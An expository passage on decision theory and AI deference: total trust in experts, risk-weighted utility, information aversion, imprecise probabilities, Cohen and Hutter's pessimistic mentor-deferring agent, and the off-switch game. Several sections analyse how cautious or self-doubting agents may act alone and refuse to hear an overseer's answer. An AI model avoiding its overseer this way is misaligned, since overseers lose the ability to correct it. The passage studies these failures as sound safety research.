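### Total trust

Blackwell's theorem is about someone who receives information and then makes the decision themselves. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask when you should be willing to let an expert decide for you. Their standard is that, for any decision, you expect the expert's choice, made using her probabilities and your utilities, to turn out at least as well as your own. They compare this kind of deference to granting power of attorney.

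They show that this standard is equivalent to a condition they call *total trust*. Total trust means that, for any quantity X and any number t, if you learned only that the expert's estimate of X was at least t, your own estimate of X should be at least t too.

One half of the equivalence is easy to see. Suppose the condition fails, so that if you learned that her estimate of X was at least t, your own estimate would still be below t. Now suppose she must choose between X and a fixed payment just under t. She takes X when her estimate is at least t, but in those cases you expect X to be worth less than the payment, so you would do better to take the payment yourself than to let her choose.

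Suppose you think that a and b are equally likely. If a is true, the expert gives it a probability of 0.9, and if b is true, she gives it 0.8. If she chooses which side of an even bet to take, she wins every time, so total trust holds. You still wouldn't copy her numbers, because if you learned that she was 90% sure of a, you would be certain of it, since she is never that confident in a when b is true. An expert who always gave the truth a probability of 0.2 would lose every bet, so you should make the decision yourself.

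Trusting an expert about the probability of every event isn't enough to make deferring to her worthwhile. In a counterexample from Dorst and colleagues, you trust an expert in this way, and an option is worth 29, −3 or −13. You give these values probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so the option's expected value is −0.26. The expert accepts it whichever opinion she turns out to hold, because each one gives it a positive expected value. If the option were an action that needed her approval, you would do better to do nothing than to ask.

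For a single yes-or-no decision, the agent can defer with much less than total trust. U only has to average above zero when the overseer says yes and below zero when the overseer says no, which is the condition for deferring to a fallible overseer. Total trust extends that condition to every quantity and every threshold, so it suits an agent that must hand over decisions before it knows what they will be.

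Total trust also depends on what the person deferring already knows. Before the file-deletion assistant reads the code, it can totally trust the user about whether to run it, because she knows her version and the assistant knows nothing she doesn't. Once the assistant sees legacy code, a yes from her would mean that she has version 2.0, where the code is worth −1, so it can no longer totally trust her on this question, even though nothing about her has changed.

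Few experts deserve trust about everything. Dorst and colleagues mention a weather forecaster whom you trust about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. They prove that totally trusting an expert about a single quantity is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimate to be more accurate than yours by every accuracy measure in a broad class, unless you are sure that the two estimates agree.

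A good score on one measure of accuracy doesn't establish that you should defer to an expert. In an example credited to Richard Pettigrew, you give an event a probability of 0.2. The expert is certain of the event if it is going to happen and gives it 0.4 if it isn't. Her average squared error is 0.128, compared with 0.16 for yours. Now suppose an action is worth +2 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Even at a probability of 0.4, she calculates an expected value of +0.2, so she approves every time. By your probabilities, the action's expected value is −0.4, so you should do nothing rather than defer to her.

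## Agents that do not simply maximise expected utility

So far the agent has scored each option by its average utility, but Neth doubts that real machines will choose this way. Good's theorem doesn't cover an agent that gives bad outcomes extra weight, has no exact probabilities, or doubts its own updating. Such an agent may refuse free information, including an overseer's answer, and Neth concludes that it might never ask the overseer.

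Designers could have good reasons to build agents that do not simply maximise expected utility. Neth argues that many people are sensitive to risk and may want their machines to be cautious too. This was a reply to a referee who suggested that if unusual decision rules are risky, we should not use them.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Suppose two people both value $100 twice as much as $50. One is indifferent between a certain $50 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing, while the other prefers the certain $50. Expected utility theory cannot account for the second person's preference, because the two options have the same expected utility. Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that this preference can be rational, and that people may differ in how much risk of a bad outcome they accept for a chance of a good one.

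Her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, but multiplies the improvement by a function of its probability. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function r rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the coin-flip is worth 25, so this person prefers the certain $50. With more than two outcomes, each step up from the worst is multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

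The p² rule has a simple interpretation. It values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent draws.

Suppose a hotel has a 0.6 chance of being worth +30 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. G is 18 and L is 8, as before, so an agent that maximises expected utility would book. Under the p² rule, booking is worth −20 + 0.36 × 50 = −2, so Robbie would do nothing if it couldn't ask.

Philosophers dispute whether risk-weighted choice is rational, though an engineer could build a machine that chooses this way in either case. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak rejects their arguments in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

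### How a cautious agent can refuse free information

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give an example with 100 equally likely tickets and a choice of two lotteries.

| Ticket | Safe lottery | Risky lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is proportional to money and r(p) = p², the risky lottery is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000, or about 990, so the agent chooses the safe one.

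Suppose the agent could first learn for free whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the risky lottery would be worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the agent would switch to it. If it isn't, the two lotteries pay the same. Learning this therefore amounts to taking the risky lottery, which the agent currently values at 990, compared with 1,000 for the other lottery, so it prefers not to know.

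Campbell-Moore and Salow, following Buchak, explain this by the risk that evidence will mislead. The information would cause someone with ticket 1 to give up $1,000 for nothing. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the possible benefits of free information always make up for this risk, but a more cautious agent may give the risk more weight.

The example assumes *sophisticated choice*, in which the agent predicts what it will prefer after hearing the news and plans accordingly. Free information would not harm an agent capable of *resolute choice*, because the agent could decide to take the safe lottery, listen to the news and keep to its plan.

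### The dominance argument

A perfect overseer's answer can't mislead in this way. These are the payoffs for the two possible values of the hotel:

| Value of the hotel | Acting | Doing nothing | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring does at least as well as either alternative in each row, and for every other possible U, because deferring to a free and perfect overseer always yields the larger of U and zero. One option *dominates* another if it is never worse and is sometimes better. Any decision rule that never prefers a dominated option must therefore permit deferring, however it uses probabilities.

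Buchak's rule meets this condition, because increasing the chance of a good outcome never lowers a gamble's value. In the example, deferring is worth 0.36 × 30 = 10.8, compared with −2 for acting and 0 for doing nothing. For the uniform beliefs used earlier, the p² rule gives:

| Range of U | Acting | Deferring | Margin of deferring | Margin with expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | −6.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8 |
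| −10 to 90 | 23.3 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| −60 to 40 | −26.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 8 |

Caution roughly doubles the confident assistant's incentive to ask, because asking protects it from the losses it now weights more heavily. In the last row, where the overseer helps only by approving good bookings, caution reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it.

Robbie doesn't need exact probabilities to justify deferring. If it considers a set of probability distributions, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives under every one of them. It also doesn't need to update its beliefs correctly, because Harriet decides and Robbie only has to carry out her answer.

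So Neth's three kinds of agent don't undermine the first part of Theorem 1. Neth nearly makes this point in a footnote that distinguishes a game in which the human's answer takes effect automatically from one in which the robot chooses again after hearing it, and places the problem of information aversion in the second.

Neth also poses a dilemma for proofs that machines will defer. Interesting results need strong assumptions that real machines may not satisfy, while weakening the assumptions to cover more machines leaves little that can be proved. The dominance argument assumes very little about the agent, but it does assume that the overseer never errs, that asking itself has no downside, and that asking doesn't change U.

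### Fallible overseers

An overseer who makes mistakes might approve a bad booking, which is worse than doing nothing, or refuse a good one, which is worse than acting. Deferring therefore no longer dominates either alternative, and the agent's choice can depend on its decision rule.

With approval rates of 0.9 and 0.2, deferring leads to +30 with probability 0.54, to 0 with probability 0.38 and to −20 with probability 0.08. Under the p² rule it is worth

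−20 + 0.92² × 20 + 0.54² × 30 ≈ 5.7.

| | Expected utility | p² rule |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 10 | −2 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Deferring, rates 0.9 and 0.2 | 14.6 | 5.7 |
| Deferring, rates 0.7 and 0.4 | 9.4 | −0.6 |

Both agents should ask the better overseer. With the worse overseer, the agent that maximises expected utility books without asking, and the cautious agent does nothing.

In the last row, Robbie also refuses free information. Suppose it could hear the worse overseer's answer and then choose for itself. It would book after a yes, when booking would be worth about 6.2 under the p² rule, but not after a no. Before hearing the answer, Robbie values that plan at −0.6, so it would rather do nothing than listen, even though it could ignore the answer.

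In this example, the cautious agent does nothing because it refuses to listen. The result is more worrying when doing nothing is also risky, as it often is in medicine.

### When doing nothing is risky

An agent that maximises expected utility needs only U, the difference in utility between acting and doing nothing. A risk-weighted agent also needs the utility of each option in each state, because it weights outcomes by how they rank from worst to best. Subtracting the utility of doing nothing can change that ranking when that utility differs between states.

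The earlier patient had a 20% chance of being ill. Treatment would raise her health from 40 to 80 if she was ill and lower it from 100 to 95 if she was well. The p² rule favours treatment when applied to these outcomes, giving 89.6 for treating her and 78.4 for leaving her untreated. When applied to U, which is +40 or −5, the same rule gives −3.2 and so counts against treatment. Using the outcomes gives the right answer, because the drug works like insurance, slightly reducing a healthy patient's health but protecting an ill one from the worst result.

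Suppose the junior doctor can ask a consultant who approves the drug for 90% of ill patients and 20% of well ones. Under the p² rule, asking is worth about 90.1, slightly more than treating at once. If the consultant approved it for only 85% of ill patients, asking would be worth about 89.3, so the cautious doctor would treat without asking. A doctor who maximised expected utility would ask in both cases.

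The cautious doctor would even avoid overhearing the less reliable consultant. After a refusal, leaving the patient untreated would look slightly better than treating her (94.7 against 93.7), so the doctor would follow the advice. Judged in advance, however, that plan is worth less than treating at once. Neth is concerned with this kind of failure, in which an agent acts alone because it doesn't want to know what the overseer thinks.

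### Agents without exact probabilities

Some agents may not have enough evidence to settle on one probability. An agent with *imprecise probabilities* uses a range instead, such as a 50% to 90% chance that an overseer's answer is correct. Under one cautious rule, the agent scores each option by its lowest expected utility across the range, then picks the option with the highest score.

Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth +30 or −20, and Robbie thinks Harriet's answer is correct with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, whether the hotel is good or bad. Booking without asking is worth 5. If Harriet says yes, the probability that the hotel is good is between 0.5 and 0.9, so Robbie books. If she says no, it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and booking could be worth as little as −15, so Robbie withdraws.

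If Harriet is right with probability q, following her answers is worth 25q − 10, which is only 2.5 at the bottom of q's range. Robbie therefore books without asking, and would decline her answer even for free. Either answer would replace an exact probability of 0.5 with a range. Philosophers call this effect *dilation*.

Learning more about the overseer solves the problem here. If Robbie could establish that she is right more than 60% of the time, even the lowest value of asking would exceed 5. The tests with planted requests described earlier can provide such evidence.

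### Agents that doubt their own updating

Neth's other argument applies to agents that do maximise expected utility. Neth (2023) argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that such an agent can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information if it isn't certain it will update by the standard rule.

A capable machine has reason to doubt that it will always update correctly. Neth cites results showing that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and that even approximating it is as hard as some of the hardest standard problems in computer science. A sufficiently advanced machine would presumably also know that it is a physical system that can malfunction. Any chance of a mistake, however small, makes rejecting information the best choice in some situation.

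Suppose, for example, that Harriet judges perfectly, but the confident assistant chooses again after hearing her and expects to do the opposite of what she said 2% of the time. It should then book at once, just as it should with an overseer who errs 2% of the time, because the outcome is the same whichever of them makes the error.

If Harriet's decision takes effect automatically, asking is again the best choice. An agent that doubts its own updating therefore has a reason to prefer a switch that works without its cooperation. A permission system that blocks a refused command works this way, but a written instruction to stop depends on how the agent interprets it.

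With a perfect overseer, an agent that chooses again after hearing her answer has a problem only if it might mishandle that answer. If it updates correctly, a risk-weighted agent or one with imprecise probabilities would know after a yes that the booking can't do harm, and after a no that it can't help.

### Choosing by the worst case

The most extreme risk function is zero unless success is certain, so the agent considers only the worst possible outcome. In the hotel example, the worst outcome of acting is −20. The worst outcome is 0 both for doing nothing and for deferring to a perfect overseer, so the agent is indifferent between those two. If there is any chance, even one in a million, that the overseer will approve a bad booking, the worst outcome of deferring is also −20, and the agent does nothing.

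In the patient example, the same rule makes the doctor treat without asking. The worst result of treating is 80, while the worst result of asking is 40 if the consultant might wrongly refuse the drug to an ill patient. The rule makes no distinction between fallible overseers, however reliable they are, so it is a poor basis for deciding when to consult one.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

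*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ignores sufficiently unlikely worst cases and can defer to a *mentor*, which is a human or a policy known to be safe. When the agent defers, the mentor chooses the action rather than approving or refusing one the agent proposes.

The agent gives a probability to each of many world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. It takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward among those models. A simplified, one-step example with invented numbers looks like this:

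| World-model | Probability | Reward from a new plan | Reward from a familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.9, the agent needs to consider only models A and B, and it chooses the new plan because that plan's worst reward is 0.6. If β is 0.95, the agent must also consider C, where the new plan yields nothing, so it chooses the familiar plan. An agent that maximised average reward would choose the new plan, which averages 0.76 compared with 0.5 for the familiar plan.

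To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, each according to its current probability. It calculates what the mentor would earn in that world and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount. Suppose the mentor would earn 0.8, the agent's own worst-case value is 0.5, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The agent defers with probability 0.3/2, or 15%. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

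Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes a given event of this kind on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of a particular world-model. This model matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking this model into account. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

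The designers don't have to describe the event, or even be able to recognise it. But w may be tiny. If w is 0.001, the result guarantees nothing at β = 0.999, and β must be 0.99999 for the guaranteed probability to reach 99%. Having the mentor make every decision for a period can help by raising the probability of accurate models before the agent acts alone.

The proof also assumes that the agent's set of world-models includes the true one and models that detect the event. The mentor's policy must be among those the agent considers, and the real rewards must always stay above some positive level. Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. Their results on reward and deferral describe the agent's long-run behaviour, but they do not specify how long it takes to reach it.

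The guarantee covers only unprecedented disasters. If the mentor once deletes the only copy of a file, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. It also does not prevent the mentor from causing a disaster, so the agent's safety depends on the mentor's.

Asking a mentor to choose an action has an advantage over asking her to approve one. Cohen and Hutter note that a person who would never stumble into a complicated failure might still not recognise the sequence of actions that leads to it. She could be a safe mentor but an unreliable overseer. The off-switch game models only the human's ability to judge proposals.

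### When values have no common scale

Every calculation so far needs U to be positive, negative or zero. Suppose the hotel is worth +30 to Harriet in comfort and −20 in savings. If she has a definite trade-off between the two but Robbie doesn't know it, this is ordinary uncertainty. Suppose her weight on comfort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with the remaining weight on savings. U then ranges from −20 to 30, G is 9 and L is 4, so Robbie should ask.

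If she has no such trade-off, U is a pair of numbers with no single sign. There is then no fact about whether the booking is good, and the approval rates a+ and a− are undefined for it.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* considers payoffs measured on several counts. One of its criteria rejects an option only if another is better on every count. The paper reports nearly the same results as for a single utility: no alternative dominates deferring to a rational human, while deferring to an error-prone human is always dominated if the robot is certain of the human's values. However, the proof covers only cases where one outcome is better than the other on every count. In other cases the robot is undecided, and the payoff formula doesn't specify what the human does.

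In the hotel example, the claim about error-prone humans fails under that criterion. If Harriet approves half the time at random, deferring averages +15 in comfort and −10 in savings. Booking is better than deferring for comfort but worse for savings, and withdrawing is worse for comfort but better for savings, so neither dominates deferring.

The paper also considers a criterion that keeps only options that are best on at least one count. Under it, Robbie should not defer, because booking is best for comfort, withdrawing is best for savings, and deferring is best for neither. The paper treats the two criteria together, but whether Robbie may defer depends on which one is used.

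The paper predicts that a robot will defer more often when it must estimate several utilities, because several are harder to learn than one and leave the robot more uncertain. This is plausible if Harriet has a trade-off that Robbie could learn. If she has none, more information about her values won't settle whether Robbie should book, and the case for asking her must rest on her right to decide.
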